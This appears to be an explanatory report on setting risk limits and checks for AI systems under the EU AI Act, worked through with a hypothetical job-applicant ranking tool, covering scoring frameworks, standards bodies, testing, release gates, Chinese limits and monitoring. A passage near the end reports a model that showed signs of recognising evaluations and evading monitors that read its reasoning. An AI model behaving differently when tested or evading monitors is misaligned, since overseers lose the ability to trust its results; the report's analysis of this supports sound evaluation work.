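1. The department's answers to the risk questions add up to 116 points. Its raw score is 116 ÷ 200 = 58%.
2. Its answers on mitigation add up to 41 points, or 82% of the maximum.
3. Because 82% is at least 80%, the questionnaire deducts 15% of the raw score. The final score is 58% × 0.85 = 49.3%.
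4. That puts the project at Level II.

| Level | Score | Expected effects of the decisions | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | Ongoing and difficult to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent and irreversible | A person |

If the department had scored 39 points for mitigation instead of 41, it would have had 78% of the maximum and no deduction. The project would have stayed at 58%, which is Level III, and a person would have had to make every final hiring decision. A sharp cut-off like this gives departments a reason to look for the points that are easiest to earn, which may not be the ones that help applicants most.

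The deduction can lower a project by only one level, and a project with a raw score above about 88% stays at Level IV however much the department does to mitigate risk. Someone evidently decided that good procedures should offset some risk but not an extreme amount.

The main advantage over EN 18228 is that two departments that give the same answers get the same level. Departments must also publish their results, so outsiders can dispute a particular answer or the points attached to it. But good answers can offset a bad one, as in the VDE method, and the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself.

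Even in Canada's framework, no score rules out building a system. The level determines which safeguards the department needs. These include approval by the head of the department at Level III and by the Treasury Board at Level IV, the highest level. Canada has fixed how to measure risk and who must accept the largest risks, but it has set no limit on how much risk they may accept.

### HUDERIA's scales for harm to rights

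The Canadian questionnaire mixes effects on rights with technical matters and costs. HUDERIA, the optional method whose text the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024, concentrates on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It asks assessors to consider four things about each possible harm:

- **Scale:** how grave the harm is for the people who suffer it
- **Scope:** how many people it affects
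- **Reversibility:** whether anyone could restore those people to their earlier position
- **Probability:** how likely the harm is

The first three together make up severity, a concept the Council took from the UN's principles on business and human rights. An earlier proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, graded the gravity of a harm as catastrophic, critical, serious, or moderate to minor. It then added together the points for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood to get a single risk index.

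For a qualified applicant who loses an interview because of her sex, the scale is probably moderate or serious. The scope could be a few dozen people if one employer uses the tool, or many thousands if it is popular. Reversibility depends mostly on timing, because an employer can still invite her the next day but not after it has hired somebody else. Rating these three separately is more informative than giving a single severity grade. For example, the ratings suggest that the provider should help employers find mistakes before they fill the job.

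Scope, meaning the number of people affected, is the doubtful factor. It makes sense for deciding which problem to work on first, but a pregnant applicant's claim is no weaker because few other applicants are pregnant. An index that adds up points can give a grave harm to a small minority the same score as a mild harm to a large group. HUDERIA partly guards against this by having assessors consult the people the system may affect, who can object to a grade. It doesn't set a cut-off, so, like EN 18228, it guides the assessors' judgement but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

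### Can a right be handled as a risk?

Some critics think all of these scales start from a mistake, because whether a right has been violated is a yes-or-no question. A court hearing a discrimination case asks whether there was an interference with a right and, if so, whether the law justified it. Ranking a woman last because she is pregnant is unlawful even if it happens to only 1% of pregnant applicants. On this view, a provider that rates a risk of "under 1%" as acceptable has planned for a certain number of violations.

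The objection is strong, but it applies to some parts of the provider's table more than others. An employer may lawfully overlook a qualified person by accident, and human recruiters do it constantly. Missing 10% of qualified applicants is a quality problem if the errors are random, but a rights problem if people lose out because of their sex, age or disability. The provider should therefore use separate rows for these two kinds of error, instead of the single row in the table above.

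Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Act promises AI that people can trust, but treats a system as trustworthy once experts have judged its risks acceptable. Whether people trust a system, and whether they have good reason to, also depends partly on the institution that uses it and their past experience of it. A rejected applicant who learns that the provider set a 10% limit and met it knows more about the provider's procedures, but hasn't been given a reason to think that 10% was the right limit or that the people who chose it had her interests in mind.

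Defenders of risk methods reply that rights law already involves judgments of degree, because the proportionality test depends on how serious an interference with a right is. Only a few absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, are exempt from this test. EU law also combines rights with risk. Since 2018, the GDPR has required organisations to assess the risk to people's "rights and freedoms" before certain kinds of data processing.

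They also argue that a provider has to decide whether to release a tool before anyone has been harmed. Unlike a court, it has no victim or facts to consider, only estimates of what might happen to people. If it refuses to estimate, it can't tell which of twenty possible problems to fix first. It also can't promise that the chance of discrimination is zero, because no hiring method can guarantee that, including the use of the human recruiters the tool replaces.

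The defenders seem right that preventing violations requires estimating how likely they are, and the critics seem right that a low probability doesn't justify a violation. These positions are compatible if a provider uses its estimates to decide what to fix and whether to release the tool, and nobody treats a low estimate as permission for the violations that remain. The AI Act leaves discrimination law in force, so a provider or employer can't answer an applicant's claim by showing that violations stayed below the provider's own limit. But very few rejected applicants go to court, so in practice that limit may be the only one that affects the tool.

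### Who writes the standards

A standard could narrow the provider's choice of limit. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the EU AI Act* (2024), also by Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, describes three options. Standards bodies could answer the hard questions about values, but they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could include only what experts already agree on, which would leave the hard questions to developers. The paper recommends the third option, which is to require providers to test their systems and publish the results so that the people affected can judge. EN 18228 looks most like the second option, since each provider decides on its own limits.

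A companion standard on bias may provide more specific answers. According to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026), a draft that opened for public comment in October will help determine how providers test for bias and what counts as fair. The membership of JTC 21, the committee that writes both drafts, is therefore important.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the committee as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. By the group's figures, 54 of the 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). The European Commission replied with a spring 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of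 the experts.

Both counts could be accurate. If the 24 consultants called themselves independent, companies would have only 38% of the seats in the campaigners' figures. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European trade union confederation ETUC runs for the committee, reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the survey and warns that the responses may not be representative. If just over half of the 146 came from outside industry and everyone who didn't respond came from inside it, outsiders would make up about 38% of all eligible participants.

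Outsiders can't look up who employs the committee's members. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under a code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations, it said it held no such documents.

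Unions and civil society have a place in the process. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and all four follow the committee's work. The small business organisation leads the working group responsible for EN 18228. The union confederation has chaired a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, and a consumer representative recently became co-chair. The EU funds some of this participation. Its grants for all kinds of standards work average about €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the union confederation.

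Funding and seats don't remove every obstacle to participation. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought the barriers to meaningful participation by civil society were prohibitive, citing the time it takes, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. At a March hearing of the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum added financial barriers and poor accessibility for people with disabilities (EESC, 2026). He argued that the EU shouldn't outsource these standards at all and that an accountable body should develop them.

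In its defence, the Commission says that the work needs technical expertise, and that the companies that will have to follow the standards have the most. It rejects applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The need for expertise is a fair point, but it is less convincing for a question such as whether a tool may miss 5% or 10% of qualified applicants, on which an engineer has no more authority than a job applicant.

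Delays have also put pressure on the process. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they call an exceptional package of measures to speed up the AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* that the two bodies had suspended their usual search for consensus and asked selected experts to finish the delayed texts. Many of the specialists involved objected, and critics thought the decision broke the bodies' own rules.

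National standards bodies still vote on the drafts and can reject them. The draft on quality management failed its first vote, which closed in January 2026, and drew 1,288 comments. On 14 October, it became the first AI Act standard that the EU cited in its Official Journal.

The Commission decides whether to cite each standard and is the last public body to check it before providers can rely on it. It can refuse to cite a standard but can't rewrite the technical content. Its checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". A standard that lets each provider choose its own acceptable level of risk doesn't obviously meet that condition, so EN 18228 may have to become more specific. The Commission could instead decide that Article 9 leaves the level open and that the standard only reflects this.

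### Who can read them

People need to see a standard to challenge it, but standards bodies earn money by selling standards. The free sample of EN 18228 includes the contents list, introduction and scope. Readers have to buy the standard to see the clauses on acceptability criteria, though some national bodies let people read drafts for free during the comment period.

In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose such standards once the EU has cited them. But it argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or agendas, which have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. So the public can see the final limit, if there is one, but not any discussion in which the drafters rejected a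 stricter one.

Corporate Europe Observatory took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that the court hadn't decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She called these issues significant because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

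Her decision, dated 25 November, mostly favoured the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission doesn't have to follow. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

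A change in the law could do more. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), it includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness and measures to make standards more accessible. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Greater speed could conflict with inclusiveness, because unions and disability groups with few staff already struggle to keep up.

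## Checks before release: design, data, training and testing

A 10% limit on missed applicants does nothing until somebody checks the ranking tool against it. A provider that leaves all its checks to the end may also find out too late that it needed different data. Most frameworks therefore spread the checks over the whole of development. For the ranking tool, they might look like this (the tool can hardly injure anyone, so the safety column covers technical failures such as a CV that the software can't read):

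| Stage | Fairness | Privacy | Safety | Evidence | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | List the groups that could lose interviews | Decide which personal data the purpose needs | List likely failures and misuse | Statement of purpose, record of consultation | Narrow the purpose or stop |
| Data | Compare the groups in the data with likely applicants; check the labels | Establish the right to reuse each application | Look for damaged or misread files | Record of sources, labels and gaps | Drop data or collect more |
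| Training | Compare possible objectives | Set and log the privacy guarantee | Try out unusual inputs | Training log, reasons for each choice | Change the objective or retrain |
| Testing | Compare errors between groups | Attack the model to find out whose data it learned from | Feed it damaged and manipulated CVs | Test plan, results, signed decision | Fix and retest, or don't release |

The AI Act enforces the early checks only indirectly. Under Article 2(8), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act doesn't apply to research, development or testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. So no authority will use the Act's data rules to stop the provider halfway through development. But when the tool goes on sale, the provider has to show that it used suitable data, and it can't do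 that without records kept during development. Other EU law, including the GDPR, applies from the start of development.

### Deciding whether to build

NIST's Map function covers what an organisation should find out before it starts, such as the system's purpose, the people it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect would be. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), this information should be enough for an "initial go/no-go decision". NIST also wants organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI, which van de Poel's hierarchy leaves out. The employer might find that a shorter application form and one more recruiter would solve its problem.

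NIST's framework calls for a halt when the risks are unacceptable, such as when severe harm is already occurring. But each organisation decides for itself whether its risks are unacceptable, and a company that sells ranking tools is unlikely to decide against building one. The AI Act removes that choice in a few cases. For example, if the provider planned to score applicants' emotions in video interviews, it would probably have to drop the idea because the Act bans inferring emotions at work.

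The intended purpose determines what later checks have to cover. Under the Act, it includes what the provider claims in its sales material. Suppose the technical documentation describes a hiring tool for office jobs, but on its website the provider promises the best candidates for any vacancy. The provider would then have to test the tool on applications for warehouse and nursing jobs too, or change the website.

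Annex A of CEN/CLC JTC 21's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 describes how to consult people about fundamental rights at this stage:

1. Set aside the people and money for a proper consultation.
2. Identify who could be harmed, with a focus on disadvantaged groups.
3. Set clear objectives.
4. Choose a method that the participants can use, and tell them enough about the system to form a view.
5. Hold the consultation, record the findings and tell the participants what came of it.

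One objective the annex suggests is defining the risk acceptability criteria. Applicants, or a union or charity acting for them, could therefore have a say in whether the tool may miss 10% of qualified people. The annex is only guidance, so a provider can conform without asking them. The annex recommends starting before design work begins, which is sensible because an objection can still change the tool's purpose at that stage. Once the tool is finished, an objection is more likely to lead to a warning in the instructions.

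Questionnaires can help a team work through this stage. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) contains 245 questions, reduced from 382 in five frameworks and matched to the stages of development. The researchers tried them out on eight AI projects and later in interviews with 28 companies. Most are yes-or-no questions, which the researchers warn can encourage box-ticking unless people also have to give evidence. For instance, a team could truthfully answer that it had identified the affected groups and still have forgotten people returning from parental leave.

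### Checking the data

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data for training, validation and testing. Its requirements cover the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it, according to RGPD's copy of the amended text, *Article 10 Data and data governance*. For each batch of past job applications, the provider should record which employer supplied it, what that employer told the applicants, and which legal basis in the GDPR permits the new use. If there is no legal basis, the provider has to leave the batch out. Removing it after training is much harder because the model has already learned from it.

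The EU AI Act also requires the data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). The provider has to work out what "sufficiently" means, but statistics can help. The test data contain only 60 qualified applicants from group B, and the provider needs about 250 to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of them that the tool selects. Since 30% of group B's applicants are qualified, the provider needs about 820 applications from the group, roughly four times as many as it has. Even data that match the population perfectly can contain too few people from a small group for a useful test.

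*Recital 67*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, extends the same requirement to the labels, which for the ranking tool are recruiters' judgements of who is qualified. The provider could have two recruiters label the same applications and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose each recruiter marks 46% of the applications as qualified, and they agree on 80% of them. By chance, they would agree on 0.46² + 0.54², or about 50%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. People often call that moderate agreement, but the recruiters still disagree about one applicant in five, which makes their labels a weak basis for a five-point limit. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the labels are fair, because the recruiters could share a prejudice.

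Clause 8.5 of the draft standard requires providers to manage data work, from acquisition and labelling to filtering and retention, in proportion to the risk. It sets no numerical limits, such as a minimum number of people from each group or a maximum error rate for labels.

### Choices in training

Article 10 also covers "relevant design choices". For the ranking tool, the main choice is what the model should learn to predict. A model that predicts whom employers hired in the past will tend to reproduce those employers' preferences. The provider could instead train it to predict a panel's judgement of who was qualified, but this costs more and the judgements may reflect the panel's own prejudices. Later job performance is closest to what the employer wants to know, but it exists only for people who got the job, so the model can't learn from it about good applicants whom the employer rejected.

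The provider can train a version for each objective and compare how the versions treat the two groups before choosing one. It should record why it chose that objective, because the final test may not reveal a bad choice if the test labels also come from past hiring decisions.

Some privacy protection also has to happen during training. With differential privacy, the provider chooses epsilon before training and has to retrain the model if it chooses badly. It should also log how many times it used the data, because the guarantee weakens with repeated use. In the worst case, ten training runs on the same applications, each with an epsilon of 1, add up to an epsilon of 10. One person's application could then make some combination of results about 22,000 times more likely, compared with 2.7 times for a single run. A provider that reports only the last run's epsilon makes the protection look much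 stronger than it is.

### Testing against limits

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It doesn't specify the level, but the provider has to state the tool's accuracy and the metrics it used in the instructions for use, so an employer can at least compare products. For the ranking tool, the limits that the provider sets before testing might include these:

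- **Fairness:** the share of qualified applicants selected differs by at most five percentage points between groups.
- **Missed applicants:** after the recruiter's check, at most 10% of qualified applicants lose an interview.
- **Privacy:** an attack that wrongly picks out 1% of other people's applications correctly identifies at most 2.7% of those in the training data.
- **Technical failure:** the tool misreads fewer than one file in a thousand, with 95% confidence.
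- **Manipulation:** in a set number of trials, adding hidden keywords in white text never gets an application selected.

The plan also needs a rule for unclear results. If the test includes too few qualified applicants from group B to show whether the system meets the five-point limit, the result should be "not enough data". Counting it as a pass would give the provider a reason to keep its tests small.

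NIST sets a stricter standard for safety than for fairness or privacy. Under its Measure function, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. The ranking tool could fail safely by sending an unreadable CV to a recruiter instead of placing it last. For fairness and privacy, the organisation only has to evaluate or examine the risks and document them. A bad result would stop the tool only under the Manage function, where the organisation decides whether deployment should proceed.

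Other parts of Measure are more demanding. Organisations should test a system in conditions similar to real use, and people who didn't build it should help assess it. Organisations should also document the risks they can't or won't measure. For example, the provider might list the effect of many employers using the same tool, which a test on one employer's applications can't reveal.

Clause 8.4 of CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft requires the provider to verify the system against its specifications and validate it for its intended purpose. The provider must finish validation before any release, including a minor update. For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests adding evidence from consultations, independent experts, equality bodies and tests in real conditions. Annex A recommends informing people of the risks and getting their express consent before measuring effects on them. In hiring,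 however, an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse.

### Gates that block a release automatically

When a customer is waiting for a release, a manager may be tempted to overlook a failed test. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes having software enforce the result. The design adds gates to the automated pipelines that software companies already use to test and release new versions. There are three gates at each of four stages (data, training, deployment and monitoring):

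- The **metric gate** compares measurements, such as the gap between groups, with a threshold.
- The **governance gate** checks legal and procedural conditions, such as consent, documentation and human approval.
- The **eco gate** compares carbon emissions, energy and water use with a budget.

A gate can pass a version, block it or limit its use. It also keeps a digitally signed record of the measurement, the threshold and the evidence. If the fairness gap is too large, for example, the software blocks the version and opens a repair ticket with examples of the problem. A human reviewer can approve the release only after a new version passes the gate. If a chatbot's answers become more toxic after training, the software restores the last version that passed, and the safety lead must approve the repair. If a system would exceed its carbon budget, the software suggests a smaller model, and a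 manager records and signs the trade-off.

Catapang gives illustrative thresholds, such as a difference of more than 0.1 between the groups' selection rates. For the ranking tool, this difference is 50% − 30%, or 0.20, so the gate would block it even though it meets the provider's five-point requirement. People still have to choose the metric and write the rule precisely. In one of Catapang's examples, the rates are 65% and 55%, and Catapang says a threshold of "> 0.1" would flag the result. But the difference is exactly 0.10, so a computer following that rule would let the version through.

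Having many gates also makes it more likely that a safe version will be blocked. Nine of the twelve gates come before or at release. If each wrongly blocked 5% of safe versions, independently of the others, about 37% of safe versions would fail at least one. Engineers who keep seeing safe versions blocked will want looser thresholds. Catapang acknowledges that organisations might set permissive thresholds to avoid blocks, and would require a documented justification and an independent review. The eco gate is especially error-prone because estimates of carbon and water use are often rough.

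The paper doesn't report a trial of the design, but it specifies how to run one. The thresholds would be fixed beforehand in a time-stamped file. The evaluators would collect 150 pre-release changes and 40 incidents from use. Two reviewers who don't know what the gates decided would label each one safe or risky, and their agreement would need a kappa of at least 0.6. The evaluators would then calculate how often the gates block safe versions and pass risky ones.

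Hiding the gates' decisions from the reviewers is a good precaution, but the sample of 150 changes is small. If 30 of them were risky and the gates passed three of those, the measured miss rate would be 10%, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Catapang also wants separate rates for each stage and metric, which would leave fewer cases for each estimate. For now, the argument for the gates rests on their success in other kinds of engineering, such as software security.

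### China's numerical limits

Chinese officials have published actual numbers for generative AI. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers services for the public, mainly those that could shape public opinion, so it would apply to a popular careers chatbot but not to the ranking tool. The English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks in five groups:

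| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting violence | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
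| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical or financial content | 20 |

The checks start with the training data. The developer samples each source before and after collecting from it, and can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", mainly meaning that it falls under the first four groups. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. Every sampled item that contains personal information needs the person's consent or another legal ground.

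The developer then tests the model's answers with a manual check and a software check, each using at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The developer also tests refusals with two sets of at least 300 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Without the 5% limit, a model could pass by refusing everything. The second set covers China's political system, history and heroes, so the model can't avoid politics altogether.

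Like the averages in the VDE method, the 90% pass mark can hide poor results in individual areas. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, the minimum size, with 50 each on gender, age and health discrimination. A model could give a discriminatory answer to all 150 and still score about 92.5%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again. The final test has its own question bank, but the instructions for building the two banks don't mention keeping their questions separate. If the banks overlap, the model may score well partly because it learned the answers in training.

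The standard is less binding than its numbers make it look. The "T" in its name marks it as recommended, although it supports the process for registering services with the authorities. The 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark are in the main text, but the refusal rates and the 96% and 98% pass marks are in an appendix "for reference". CSET doubts how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. The standard is more open than the EU's process in that it names the people and organisations that drafted it, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

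### How a system can pass and still fail in use

Even a careful test can mislead if the people in the test data differ from those who will apply. Suppose 10 of the 60 qualified group B applicants in the test data have foreign degrees. The tool selects 4 of those 10 and 44 of the other 50, so it selects 80% of the 60 overall. At an employer where half of group B's qualified applicants have foreign degrees, that rate would fall to 64%. If group A's rate stayed at 80%, the gap between the groups would be 16 percentage points instead of zero. The provider could prevent this by testing on applications from each kind of employer it sells to, or by stating in the instructions which kinds it hasn't tested.

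Providers can also weaken a test after seeing the results, for example by raising the limit from five points to ten. A time-stamped plan makes this easier to detect, but a provider can still retrain and retest the tool until a version passes by chance. Suppose the tool really selects 80% of qualified applicants from group A and 70% from group B. If the test includes 60 qualified applicants from group B, the tool has about a one in four chance of appearing to meet the five-point limit. If the provider retrains it five times without narrowing the real gap, and tests each version on new applications, the chance that at least one version passes is about 75%. The provider could then truthfully report that the version it released had passed. An assessor should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

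Developers of general-purpose models can't check whether the training data represent the people affected, because customers may use the same model to rank applications, summarise contracts or write poems. A provider that builds a ranking tool on such a model can state the tool's purpose and test the finished product, but it probably can't find out where all the training data came from or who labelled them. CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft requires procedures to ensure that components from suppliers meet the requirements, but a small provider has little power to make a large AI company open its records. The Chinese approach of testing for content that no service should produce is more practical for these models, though it doesn't show whether a model ranks applicants fairly.

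All of these tests rely on a system behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't, because engineers had programmed them to recognise emissions tests. An advanced language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In its report on the abilities and risks of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, November 2026).

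Signs that a model recognises a test don't prove that it behaves better as a result, but the effect on the test results could be large. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the measured rate is 2%. Running ten times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. A small model that only ranks CVs probably can't tell a test from real use, but a tool built on a large language model might, especially if the test CVs are invented and look artificial. Real applications make better test material, but the provider can't be sure that the tool behaves the same way in use until employers are using it.

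## Checks after release: use, monitoring, change and withdrawal

When an employer starts using the ranking tool, it takes over several decisions that the provider's test results depend on: which jobs to use the tool for, which recruiters work with it and often how far down the list they read. In the provider's test, 460 of the 1,000 applicants were qualified. The tool also selected 460 applicants, including 80% of the qualified ones. An employer with ten vacancies might consider only the top 100, who could include at most 22% of the qualified applicants. The gap between the groups could also be very different at that cut-off from the one the provider measured.

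The provider can test several cut-offs and state in the instructions which ones its results cover. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, which reproduces the law, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions and use them to monitor the system. If the instructions don't mention cut-offs, the employer has little reason to think its choice of cut-off matters.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

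Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover ordinary private employers, so a supermarket chain can use such a system to rank 50,000 job applications without the assessment that a town council must do to rank 50.

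The assessment has six parts, which a council might fill in like this:

| Required content | Possible answer for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| The process that will use the system | The personnel office ranks applications for office jobs; recruiters read the top of the list and a random half of the rest |
| How long and how often | Two years, about once a month |
| Who it is likely to affect | All applicants, especially group B, disabled people and people returning from parental leave |
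| The specific risks to them | Qualified people lose interviews |
| Human oversight | Two trained recruiters can overrule any ranking |
| Measures if the harm occurs | The office stops using the tool, rereads the applications and handles complaints |

The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and updates the assessment when something changes. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one the provider has done. Since the Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026, it can also copy relevant parts from the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR may require. This saves work, but a council that starts from its data protection assessment may write a lot about privacy and very little about fairness.

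The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment in November 2026. It is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Deployers will have to use the final version, which should make assessments easier to compare.

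Article 27 is a weak check on deployment, because it requires an assessment but not a good result. A council could report that the tool will probably deny many disabled applicants an interview, describe its complaints procedure, and deploy the tool anyway. The authority might then intervene, or discrimination law might stop the council, but Article 27 itself doesn't set a level of harm that blocks deployment. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether this model of assessment is adequate, with a focus on vulnerability and intersectionality (how several disadvantages can combine). For example, if the council lists women and group B separately, it may never check what happens to women in group B.

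### Oversight, notice and complaints

Article 26 requires private employers, as deployers, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hiring tool doesn't stop being high-risk just because a person makes the final decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

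The quality of oversight affects whether the tool meets the provider's own limits. It meets the 10% limit on missed applicants only if a recruiter reads 270 of the unselected applications and recognises every qualified person among them. At three minutes each, this takes 13.5 hours. A recruiter who gets one four-hour afternoon has 53 seconds for each application. If the recruiter then recognises only half of the qualified people, the share who lose an interview rises to 15%, although the software hasn't changed. An employer can check whether the recruiter is missing qualified people by asking a second recruiter to reread some of the same applications.

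Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An outside applicant must therefore be told that the tool is in use, but the notice doesn't have to include its error rates or the cut-off. Employers must separately inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. They have to ask for it, though, and a rejected applicant can easily mistake the ranking for a recruiter's decision.

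The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, from CEN/CLC JTC 21, defines a complaint as a claim that a system breaks the rules or has caused or is causing harm, so a job applicant doesn't need proof to complain. The draft also recommends that providers give deployers a way to pass on what people tell them about risks. This helps because ten employers might each receive one complaint about parental leave and dismiss it, while the provider would see a pattern.

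### What the provider has to monitor

Clause 9.4 of the draft requires the provider to monitor each system from its release until nobody uses it. The provider must collect information from deployers, logs, regulators and complaints, and look for new risks as well as known ones. If it can't monitor the system without the deployer's help, it must put suitable monitoring requirements in the instructions.

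The provider also has to define in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. The draft lists several kinds, which for the ranking tool might be:

- **A single event:** the software puts an unreadable CV in last place.
- **Several events within a period:** five employers report the same fault in a month.
- **A gradual shift:** the tool selects fewer and fewer people from group B.
- **A result outside a permitted range:** the gap between groups exceeds five percentage points.

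The draft again leaves the provider to set the numbers. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems apply.

### How long it takes to notice a change

A gradual shift is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications a month, 200 of them from group B. The tool selected 30% of group B in testing, so it should select about 60 of them in a typical month. This number varies by chance, with a standard error of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. If the provider sets an alarm at three standard errors below 60, it sounds at 40 or fewer selections. While the true rate stays at 30%, a false alarm occurs in about one month in a thousand.

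Now suppose the true rate falls to 25%, perhaps because an update makes the system misread some CV layouts. There are then 50 selections in a typical month, and 40 or fewer in only about 6% of months. On average, the alarm takes 17 months to sound. By then, about 170 people in group B have missed selection, or ten a month. Article 26 requires the employer to keep its logs for at least six months, so one that keeps them only that long will have deleted most of the evidence.

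Pooling the data can shorten the delay. Over five months, group B sends 1,000 applications, and three standard errors below the expected 300 selections is 256. If the true rate has fallen to 25%, the total will be 256 or lower about 68% of the time, so the average wait is about seven months. But pooling also delays the response to a severe failure. If the tool suddenly selected nobody from group B, the monthly check would catch it at the end of the first month, while the pooled check might take five months.

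A cumulative-sum chart keeps a running total of small shortfalls. The provider picks a reference value halfway between the good and bad rates, here 55 selections a month, and updates the total S every month:

S = max(0, previous S + 55 − selections)

The total, S, rises in bad months and falls back towards zero in good ones. The alarm sounds when S reaches 22. Suppose the tool selects 52, 47, 51 and 46 people in four successive months. None of these numbers is near 40, but S rises to 3, 11, 15 and then 24, so the alarm sounds in the fourth month.

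| Method | Alarm | Average wait if the rate falls to 25% | False alarms while the rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | 40 or fewer of 200 | 17 months | 1 in about 1,000 months |
| Five months pooled | 256 or fewer of 1,000 | 7 months | 1 in about 4,000 months |
| Cumulative sum | S of 22 or more | 5 months | 1 in about 1,000 months |

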